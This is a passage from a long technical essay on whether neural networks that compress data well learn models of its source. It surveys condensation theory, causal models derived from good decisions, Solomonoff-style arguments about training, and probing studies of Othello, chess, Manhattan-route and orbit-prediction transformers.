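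The clinic has no useful natural latent. All four combinations of infection and test result occur, so the only latent we could always work out from either variable alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why they are related. Using X itself as the latent satisfies mediation, but knowing Y still leaves 0.469 bits of X's one bit of uncertainty. More tests would help. If the two observations were separate batches of 21 independent tests on the same patient, each batch would leave less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the infection, and any latent that explained the relation between the batches would almost determine whether the patient was infected.

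Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) extends this kind of agreement to many hidden variables. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts condensation with ordinary compression. Ordinary compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it so that answering a typical question requires only a small part.

In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, a model labels each hidden variable with the set of observations it contributes to. The variables that contribute to an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a group of observations is the total number of bits in all the hidden variables that contribute to any of them, and it can't be lower than the group's entropy. Ordinary compression requires a low score only for all the observations together, while condensation requires one for every group.

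For example, suppose each of two observations consists of two fair bits. The first bit is the same in both, and the second bits are independent. There are three ways to organise the three distinct bits:

| Organisation of the bits | Score for both observations | Score for the first | Score for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits in one block | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The first observation, then the new bit in the second | 3 | 2 | 3 |
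| The shared bit and two private bits | 3 | 2 | 2 |

All three compress the pair of observations to three bits, but only the last has the lowest possible score for every group. The summary applies the same method to 36 points in the plane, arranged in four clusters that form two larger groups. A model that predicts each point from the earlier ones scores very well on the full set but very poorly on most subsets. A model with separate variables for the groups, the clusters and the clusters' common shape does much better.

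A condensation is perfect if every score is as low as possible. This requires that each observation alone determine all the hidden variables that contribute to it, and that the variables satisfy certain independences. Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same data must agree in the following sense. For any set of observations, the hidden variables for that set and all larger sets containing it together determine the corresponding variables in the other condensation, and vice versa. The agreement between natural latents is the special case with one shared variable.

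Real data rarely allow perfect scores. Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations, which allows for some information leaking into neighbouring variables. *Research directions in condensation* describes several cases that remain difficult. In a picture of a tree, one variable might describe the tree's position and others its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, we can't recover the tree's variable without also using the branches' variables. A random walk has no natural places to divide it, so two good models may divide it differently. Eisenstat then expects each variable in one model to depend on a few variables in the other, rather than match one exactly. It is also unclear so far how the assumptions behind the clearest theorems relate to compression.

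These results limit how much two good models can disagree, but they don't identify causes. In the example with the shared bit, the perfect condensation is the same whether the first observation passed the bit to the second, the second passed it to the first, or both received it from elsewhere.

### Causal models from good decisions

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt derive causal models from successful action instead of compression. For example, suppose an agent bets on infections at the clinic. The clerk has written "positive" on a patient's form, and a bet that costs 70 pence pays a pound if the patient is infected. If X causes Y, the chance of infection is still 50%, so the agent should decline. If Y causes X, the chance is 90%, so it should accept. Anyone who knows that the agent bets well can infer the causal direction from its decision, and can also find the probability by varying the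 price.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) generalise this to a decision task with many variables. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its reward, and that the best decision depends on how those variables behave. For almost all such tasks, we can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the reward if we know the best policy for every local intervention and every random mixture of these interventions. The proof varies the mixture until the best decision changes. At that point, two decisions have the same expected reward, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the agent is nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximately correct. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later result that covers agents whose decisions do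 affect the other variables.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *General agents contain world models*, using a variety of goals instead of interventions. The agent acts in a fully visible environment with finitely many states, and can eventually get from any state to any other. We can estimate how often an action leads to a certain state by having the agent choose between two goals: to see that outcome at most r times in 100 attempts, or to see it more than r times. A capable agent will choose the goal that is more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 70%, its choice will switch when r is close to 70. Longer goals allow more attempts, which makes the estimate more accurate. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only one-step goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

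The breadth of the goals is essential. In an environment with ten states and four possible actions in each, an agent that is optimal for only one goal has a policy that selects one action for each state. That policy contains at most 20 bits, which is far too few to specify the environment's 360 independent transition probabilities.

Both theorems also concern what an observer can work out from an agent's choices, without restricting how the agent makes them. A huge table listing the right action for every intervention or goal would satisfy both theorems. The table would contain the information about the environment, but the agent would have no separate causal graph to consult. Wendong and colleagues identified the same difference between two machines that compute the same function. Ruling out such a table requires either limiting the agent's size or examining its internal workings.

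The theorems also don't explain how an agent could acquire such competence from passive data. To bet well after the clerk has changed the forms, the agent must have seen the results of similar changes, received information about them, or started with assumptions that favour one direction. The clinic's ordinary records would not rule out any of the three accounts in the table, which lead to different bets.

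## How training a neural network differs from finding the shortest program

To build a language model, engineers choose the design of a network, give its weights random starting values, and then adjust all the weights by gradient descent, in many small steps that each lower the log loss on a sample of the training text. They don't search for the shortest program that prints the text. The theorems of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov don't cover gradient descent, so anyone who wants to apply them to trained networks needs a separate argument that training comes close to the ideal those theorems describe.

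### Training as a search over programs

Sutskever gave the best-known argument of this kind in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports on the talk, and the forum post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a transcript.

Sutskever started from a puzzle about learning without labels. With labelled examples, a short proof shows that a network will do well on new examples from the same source if it fits many more examples than it has degrees of freedom. No such proof explained why learning to predict unlabelled text or pixels should help with a different task, such as sorting pictures into categories.

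Sutskever explains unsupervised learning through joint compression. Let X be a large unlabelled dataset and Y the data for the task. Suppose a compressor needs 900,000 bits for X alone and 50,000 for Y alone, but only 930,000 for the two together. The 20,000 bits it saves come from structure that X and Y share, and a predictor for Y can use the same structure. The shortest program exploits shared structure at least as well as any compressor, apart from the fixed number of bits needed to describe that compressor. Sutskever therefore described Kolmogorov compression as the ideal form of unsupervised learning, because someone who used it could be sure that no other method would get much more help from X.

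He then linked this ideal to neural networks. A network with many layers is a circuit that can run small programs with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Gradient descent searches through the weights, and so in effect through these programs. A bigger network can run more of them, so on this view it comes closer to the Kolmogorov compressor.

As evidence, Sutskever cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which transformers learned to predict the next pixel of an image. The better they predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could recognise objects from the transformers' internal activity. The method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but fell somewhat short of the best unsupervised methods on the harder ImageNet collection. Sutskever chose images because he thought one could explain language models' abilities without mentioning compression.

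The steps about ideal compression are theorems, but treating gradient descent as program search is an analogy, which Sutskever said works "if you squint hard enough". According to the forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a listener pointed out that the analogy fails in one respect, because the order of the data affects the training of a network but not Kolmogorov complexity.

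### What the training loss leaves out

Sutskever mentioned that a full code length must also include the network's parameters, which the training loss leaves out. If two networks have the same log loss, training treats them as equally good, even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a billion.

Most engineers do add a mild penalty called weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that this penalty is related to program length. The theorem concerns transformers that can apply the same layer as many times as they need, with weights that are multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest possible sum of the weights' sizes, measured in units of δ, approaches

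K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in the positions of the non-zero weights. The value of each weight holds only a few bits, but specifying which of a million possible connections it belongs to takes about 20. A function with a million-bit program therefore needs only about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

This brings weight decay closer to Occam's razor than it looks, but only for a network that has reached the lowest possible total of loss and penalty. Musat notes that the result doesn't extend to the whole range of networks that fit the data. In preliminary work, the usual random distributions over network weights did not seem to favour functions the way Solomonoff's prior does.

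### Whether training finds the short solutions

A more direct remedy is to train on the full code length. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask whether some code for a transformer's weights would make this equivalent to looking for the shortest program. They prove that such codes exist. As the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, the shortest two-part code for any set of labels falls to the ideal value,

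min { K(f) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, f) },

up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The minimum is over all computable models f.

The proof builds a transformer that acts as an interpreter. Most of its weights simulate a universal machine, and adjustable symbols placed before the input contain the program that machine runs. The number of layers limits how many steps the program can take, and the number of extra symbols limits its memory. Under the code, the description of the weights is as long as the program plus a fixed amount for the interpreter.

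Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly, so Shaw and colleagues also designed a code that describes each weight by a range of likely values. A weight whose exact value matters little then takes few bits. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They used a compiler to turn a short program for parity directly into weights, so they knew a good solution existed.

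| Starting weights | What training minimises | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy outside the training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss | Not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Full code length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | Full code length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training example correctly. The compiled solution's full code length is more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent didn't find that solution from a random start. A smaller experiment suggested one reason. A short description requires the weights to cluster tightly around a few values, but during training the clusters merged into a single broad one.

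Parity is notoriously hard for transformers, and Shaw and colleagues suggest trying other optimisers and codes. Still, the experiment shows that an objective can have its minimum at the right program while training stops millions of bits away. The analogy with program search combines having the right objective with finding its minimum.

### A limited number of steps

An ordinary transformer passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers before it predicts the next one. Whatever its weights, it can't run a short program that needs more sequential steps than those layers allow. Musat notes that networks with bounded depth or memory are not universal machines. They become universal if they can repeat their layers and use unlimited memory, or if they can write intermediate results as text before answering.

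People now routinely have language models write out intermediate steps when solving problems, but a standard compression test doesn't allow this, because it takes the model's probabilities for the next symbol directly. This restriction can matter. When Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, those that wrote out intermediate rows achieved shorter codes, given enough computation. Sutskever's version of the argument allows for limited computation, so its ideal is the best program within certain time and memory limits, as with epiplexity. That program may be very different from the shortest one.

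### When the source is not on the list

A mixture is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best model on its list, but that model may still be poor. Suppose a learner considers only two models of a coin, one in which it lands heads 90% of the time and one in which it lands heads 10% of the time, and the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After 513 heads and 487 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the learner favours the first model by about 6 × 10^24 to one. Its code for the flips takes 1,697 bits, while sending them uncompressed would take 1,000. If tails later lead by the same margin, the learner becomes just as certain of the other wrong model.

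This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because Solomonoff's list contains every computable source, including the fair coin. A network's list is limited by its design and size.

Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that this problem can persist even when the list contains a very good classifier. In their example, every model assumes its classifier is equally reliable on all examples, but some examples are easy and others hard. Choosing the shortest two-part code then keeps selecting a classifier that makes more errors than the best one on the list, however much data the learner sees. A Bayesian mixture fails in the same way. Dominance still limits its code length, but when all the probability models are wrong, a short code no longer ensures few errors.

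### Small errors in the average loss

Even with a suitable list, training stops a little short of the lowest possible loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out how this can affect the convergence theorem. They consider a network trained on sequences from many sources, where source μ supplies a share w of the sequences. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture that weights each source by its share. If the shares are proportional to 2^−K, this mixture is a version of Solomonoff's predictor.

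Suppose the network's expected total log loss is at most η bits above the minimum. Li and Teng prove that its total squared error on source μ is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term resembles Solomonoff's bound. The second can be enormous because 1/w grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the source.

For example, suppose a source that always prints the same sequence has a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, and the mixture gives the opening stretch of that sequence the same probability. We could change the mixture so that, after seeing that opening, it treats the next 10,485 symbols as coin flips. This raises the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, because only about one sequence in a million starts that way. But on the source's sequence, the changed predictor needs 10,485 bits for those symbols, while the exact mixture needs at most 20 for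 the whole endless sequence.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur on infinitely many sources in a universal mixture. However, the average extra error over all sources, weighted by their training proportions, is only proportional to η. They think this partly explains why models can do well on broad benchmarks but badly in rare situations. Their theorem also suggests that including more examples of rare but important tasks would partly remedy the problem. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the extra error is at most proportional to log C + Cη.

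The worst case requires a flaw exactly where it would do the most harm. Gradient descent might rarely produce such a flaw, but the average loss alone isn't enough to rule one out.

### Signs of a preference for simplicity

Several experiments suggest that networks are closer to general-purpose compressors than these gaps would imply. In one from 2023, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the recordings to 30.3%.

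Chinchilla's weights didn't change during the test, so it had to pick up the patterns in each piece of data from the part it had already read, which requires some general method for finding regularities. As with Llama 2 on Wikipedia, the result reverses if we count the parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, and each dataset was one gigabyte, so the compressed size including the parameters is more than 14,000% of the original.

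Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks designed for images could compress datasets from unrelated fields. They also found that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, even with random weights. Chris Mingard and colleagues studied this bias in detail in 2025, using networks that compute a yes-or-no answer from a few binary inputs. With seven inputs there are 2^128 possible functions, nearly all of them complex. When the researchers drew the weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. Using this bias and how well each function fitted the data, they accurately predicted what networks learned through gradient descent.

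These findings support Sutskever's argument at one of its weak points, because they show a bias towards simplicity that doesn't depend on an explicit penalty for the weights. But researchers usually measure simplicity with a method like Lempel–Ziv coding. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object that this is a weak test. Such a method would miss the short program that generates the digits of π, for example. Favouring repetitive patterns is only one requirement for resembling Solomonoff's predictor, and ordinary compressors such as gzip also meet it.

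### Networks trained on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's predictor through their training data. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. A network that predicted this output as well as possible would be Solomonoff's predictor. In practice, the researchers had to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. They proved that training would converge on the ideal as these limits rise, if the network can represent the right predictor and training finds it. They called these two assumptions unrealistic.

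The researchers also tested how well networks average over many possible sources by training them on data for which the best predictions could be calculated. Each source was a random tree that looked back at most 24 bits. Context tree weighting averages over trees of this kind, so it gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it on sequences of 256 bits. So gradient descent can produce a network that behaves like a mixture of very many sources, at least when it trains on samples from exactly that mixture.

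On the universal machine's output, larger networks also did better, and large transformers transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. It is harder to tell how close they came to the optimum. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, point out that nobody could calculate the ideal predictions for this data, so the experiment could only compare the networks' losses with a loose upper limit. Zenil and colleagues add that the preference for short programs came from the process that generated the data. Ordinary text is not guaranteed to have that preference, and a network that minimises log loss on it reproduces whatever mixture of sources the text contains.

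### Language models inside a universal mixture

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary language models also approximate Solomonoff's predictor. As Zenil and colleagues describe it, the construction combines a trained model, an arithmetic decoder and the compressed form of a text x into a program that prints x. Varying a random seed gives a family of such programs. All of them belong to Solomonoff's mixture, so their combined weight can't exceed the universal probability M(x). A lower log loss makes the compressed text shorter, which increases the family's weight.

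This shows that training raises a lower bound on M(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and raising the lower bounds on both doesn't necessarily bring their ratio closer to the correct one. The same is true of the running totals that approximate M.

Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of the work explicitly assumes the missing condition, which is that the family's total weight is already close to M(x). A lower training loss does not establish this. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) attributes to Sterkenburg the more general doubt that any computable approximation can have the optimality properties of the ideal.

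### Testing language models on streams of digits

Zenil and colleagues tried to settle this by measurement. They defined a set of 177,591 small programs that print endless sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit or a short block, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits to describe, while a rule based on the previous two digits takes 20.43 bits and so gets about 117,000 times less weight. The set is small enough for a computer to calculate the mixture exactly.

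The reference mixture also included the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, with a weight of 0.10. The KT code is a learning rule like Laplace's that starts with an imaginary count of one half for each digit and ignores the digits' order. By dominance, a mixture that gives the KT code this weight needs at most log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32, more bits than the KT code on any sequence.

The researchers then gave digit sequences to 26 versions of openly available language models, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the next digit. After 24 digits, every model's code was more than 3.32 bits longer than the KT code on that model's worst sequence. The difference was 4.5 bits for the best model, 128 for the worst and 36.5 for the median, or about 1.5 extra bits per digit for the median model.

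The limit of 3.32 bits depends only on the weight of 0.10, which the researchers chose. A mixture that gave the KT code a weight of one in a thousand could use 10 more bits than that code does. Solomonoff's predictor might do worse still, since its guarantee depends on how many bits a universal machine needs to describe the KT code. If that description took 100 bits, the theory would allow a gap of 36.5 bits after 24 digits. The small programs don't supply the guarantee either, because all of them would soon fail on a sequence of random digits, and a mixture of these programs alone would give the data a probability of zero.

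A gap that keeps growing is more informative, because dominance requires the gap to stay below some fixed limit. Zenil and colleagues tracked the gap for six models over 256 digits. For the three that had done best, it levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the KT code a small weight. For the other three, it was still growing at the end. This suggests that their gaps have no limit, though 256 digits are too few to rule out a very high one.

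The researchers also tested whether the models' probabilities could come from any weighting of the 177,591 programs, and rejected this in 80 of 91 cases. In the other 11, the models' answers varied too much between repeated runs to tell. But a model fails this test if it gives any noticeable probability to a sequence that none of the programs can print, so Solomonoff's predictor would fail too, because it includes many other programs.

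If Sutskever's argument is right, larger networks should come closer to the ideal. The researchers scored each model on how much its losses depend on program length. A score of 0 means they depend on it as much as the mixture's do, and 1 means as little as the KT code's do. The Qwen3.5 models improved from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, but the Gemma 4 models got worse, from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. When the researchers put a space after each digit, much of the Qwen trend disappeared, and one Gemma model moved from 2.47 to −1.74. They conclude that the test does not show that size helps or hurts. They also had to ignore any probability the models gave to symbols other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model.

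Zenil and his collaborators have an interest in the outcome, because they developed the rival methods they recommend as a better route to Solomonoff-style prediction. These methods estimate complexity by running large numbers of small programs. The paper's comparison gives only limited support for the recommendation. The researchers gave several predictors the first 16 bits of a sequence and tested them on the next 64. Predictors given a list of 11,250 candidate rules, including the right one, easily beat a small transformer trained only on those 16 bits. The most accurate predictor, at 74.8%, gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the bits. Weighting the rules by program length lowered the accuracy to 65.4%.

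Ozelim and Zenil ran a second test with a different machine. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and calculated exactly what a program-weighted mixture would predict from a few examples of a hidden program's input and output. Language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but 45 of the 46 models gave probabilities that were further from the mixture's than those from choosing every symbol at random. The models didn't know which machine the researchers had picked, and Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that another machine would have given different ideal probabilities.

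One of their results depends less on the machine. The examples contain no errors, so each new one can only rule out wrong programs, and the probability of the right program can never fall. A mixture may still switch from a right answer to a wrong one for a while if a wrong program that fits the data has more weight. The reference mixture did this 46 times and switched from wrong to right 406 times, and it had recovered every lost answer by the eighth example. The language models switched from right to wrong 6,545 times and from wrong to right 13,702 times. In 24% of the cases where a model had ever found the right answer, its answer after eight examples was wrong.

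## Whether networks that compress well have modelled the source

A network can fall well short of Solomonoff's predictor and still contain a model of the source of its data. Some researchers have looked for indirect signs of such models by checking whether better compressors are also better at other tasks. Others have trained networks on data from a fully known source, such as a board game or a street map, and compared what the networks learned with that source.

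### Compression and test scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compares 31 language models from early 2024 or before. The researchers measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, not counting the model's parameters. They compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For the general-purpose models, the correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfectly straight line as bits per character fall. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about three percentage points.

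The correlation between compression and test scores was significantly weaker when the text didn't match the tests, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages. They left three models out of the mathematics analysis because those models had probably seen benchmark questions during training. The three models scored higher than their compression predicted. A larger network or more training usually improves both compression and scores, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other.

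Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models for writing code in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were partly measuring whether models put their answers in the right format. One model left 136 answers blank on a single benchmark, but only one after brief extra training on 4,995 correctly formatted examples. With this training, and with tests covering more programming languages and tasks, they found a correlation of −0.956 between code length and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. A linear relationship on that scale means that each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor.

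The relationship is much weaker among models that differ only slightly. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) analysed 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents but with different tokenizers, the components that cut text into the fragments a model reads. The correlation between code length and score ranged from 0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on mathematical word problems, so code length accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on any test. This is partly because the scores varied little, only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs.

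Schaeffer and Koyejo also identify a more general reason. The code length of a correct multiple-choice answer includes the bits needed to establish that the reply will be one of the options. A model that gives the four options a combined probability of 1/1,024, and the correct option three-quarters of that, chooses correctly but needs 10.4 bits to encode the answer. Another model that gives the options a combined probability of 1/16, and the correct one only a fifth of that, needs just 6.3 bits but chooses a wrong answer. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in code length between tokenizers came from the bits that establish that the reply is one of the options, which don't affect which option the model chooses.

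The training goal can also affect compression and ability differently. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several symbols at once often write better code but compress it less well. Compressed length is therefore a useful guide to large differences in ability, but neither it nor a benchmark score shows how a model reaches its answers.

### Boards inside game-playing networks

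In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer called Othello-GPT, which learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves in randomly generated games. The training data did not include the rules or any pictures of the board.

The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was accurate, but a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. They therefore altered the activity until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, and checked which moves Othello-GPT then predicted. The predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, so the information about the board was affecting them.

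*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) simplified both steps. A linear formula is enough to read the board if the probe labels each square as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer then changes how the network represents a square.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) extended the method to chess, with a network trained to predict records of real games one character at a time. This network too represented the board, and changing that representation changed its moves. It also estimated the players' skill, which helps with prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Adding a vector for high skill multiplied its win rate by up to 2.6.

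In these experiments, a network counts as having a model if we can read the state of the game from its activity and if editing that state changes its predictions accordingly. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that a board position is specific to one game and leaves out the mechanism that generates the moves. The objection is weaker for the random Othello games, where the source does little more than pick among the legal moves. In real chess games, the source includes the players' plans, so a correct board is only part of a model of the source.

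### A map of Manhattan

Another way to test whether a network has modelled the source of its data is to look only at its output. The simplest version checks whether the network's top-ranked next move is legal, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that passing this test can be weak evidence of a model. In their example, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column only becomes illegal once it is full.

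Vafa and colleagues use a stricter definition. They treat the source as a machine with finitely many states, and a network has recovered it if it allows exactly the legal sequences. In practice, a network "allows" a sequence if it gives every step a probability above a small threshold, usually 1%. They prove that a network meets this definition exactly when it allows the right set of next steps after every legal sequence. However, a network that is nearly always right about the next step can still be far from recovering the machine.

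They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments, and trained transformers on routes through it. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them. Some networks trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

Two tests examine more than the next turn. The merging test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and measures whether the network allows the same continuations after both. (Vafa and colleagues call this "sequence compression", but it doesn't measure code length.) The separation test compares routes that lead to different states, and measures how many of the distinguishing continuations the network gets right. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing the network's turns with random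 legal ones.

| Training routes | Preferred turn is legal | Merging score | Separation score (recall) | Valid routes with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 74% |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or would have had to pass over others. A map drawn from genuine routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

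These tests don't measure how close the networks came to the best possible code length, since a network can prefer a legal turn and still give it a badly wrong probability. The shortest-route data also contain no detours, so a network's predictions after a detour don't affect its code length. Solomonoff's theorem likewise doesn't guarantee good predictions after histories that the source never produces. The variety of the data also seems to matter in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games did well on their tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at both.

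### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. They calculated the network's average pattern of activity for each intersection, then matched its activity to these patterns to identify the taxi's position. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its actual position and adding the pattern for a different one. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. When they used the patterns of randomly chosen intersections instead, it did so in only 8%.

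The network represented the streets too. For 77% of them, when the researchers added the pattern for an intersection and then supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most. Other activity encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but was far worse at reaching distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. This happens mostly on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which were rare in training. The researchers also examined 146 pairs of routes from Vafa's merging test. In every pair, the network had identified the correct shared intersection after both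 routes, including in 94 that failed the test. Those failures came later, during the continuations.

When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the merging score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on a test with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation, but many failures remained even with this help from researchers who knew where the taxi was.

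The defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Their average activity patterns identified only 13% to 17% of the intersections with 90% accuracy. That figure depends partly on how one reads the activity, since Vafa's own probe had located the taxi in more than 90% of cases in the same kinds of network. But these networks also almost never coped with the forced detours, so the better internal evidence agrees with their poor performance.

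### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other motions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems would also learn the law of gravity. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

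They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. The predictions were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that matched the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

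This test defines a world model by how a network generalises. If the network has learned the state of the source, then after training on a few examples of a new task, it should give the same answer to inputs that share a state and usually different answers to inputs that don't. Information that a probe can extract from the network counts as part of a world model only if the network uses it when learning a new task.

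The force test is harder than it looks because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. Even someone who knew Newton's laws could hardly work out the mass from the positions. This can explain some errors in the predicted forces, but not the missing dependence on distance.

Vafa and colleagues found similar weaknesses in Othello networks. When they trained one to report the board, it often reported a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves. On other new tasks, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. In Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns also had similar patterns. But the individual intersections remained distinguishable, so this grouping alone doesn't prove that a map is missing. The grouping even helped, because a network that confuses two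 such intersections will still make a legal turn.

### Training choices that lead to Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own label. Neighbouring labels started out as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances accurately enough to calculate a force that depends on them.

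Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the team added noise to the training inputs to make the network correct them. The predictions became more accurate, but the network still didn't represent the force precisely.

Limiting how many earlier positions the network could use made the decisive difference. Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next, because the difference between them gives the velocity. When the network could use only two, a linear formula recovered the force from its activity with an R² of 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. This network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue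 along it.

The program that generated the data calculated each orbit from Newton's law, so the network limited to two positions had the better model of the source's mechanism. But the network with 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law describe exactly the same paths for a single planet around a fixed sun. These data therefore provide no reason to prefer the law, and the researchers had to build that preference into the network's design.

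Their test was easier than Vafa's in one respect, because the sun's pull was equally strong in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also read the networks' activity without editing it, so we can't tell how much the predictions depended on the force.

### Equal losses and different insides

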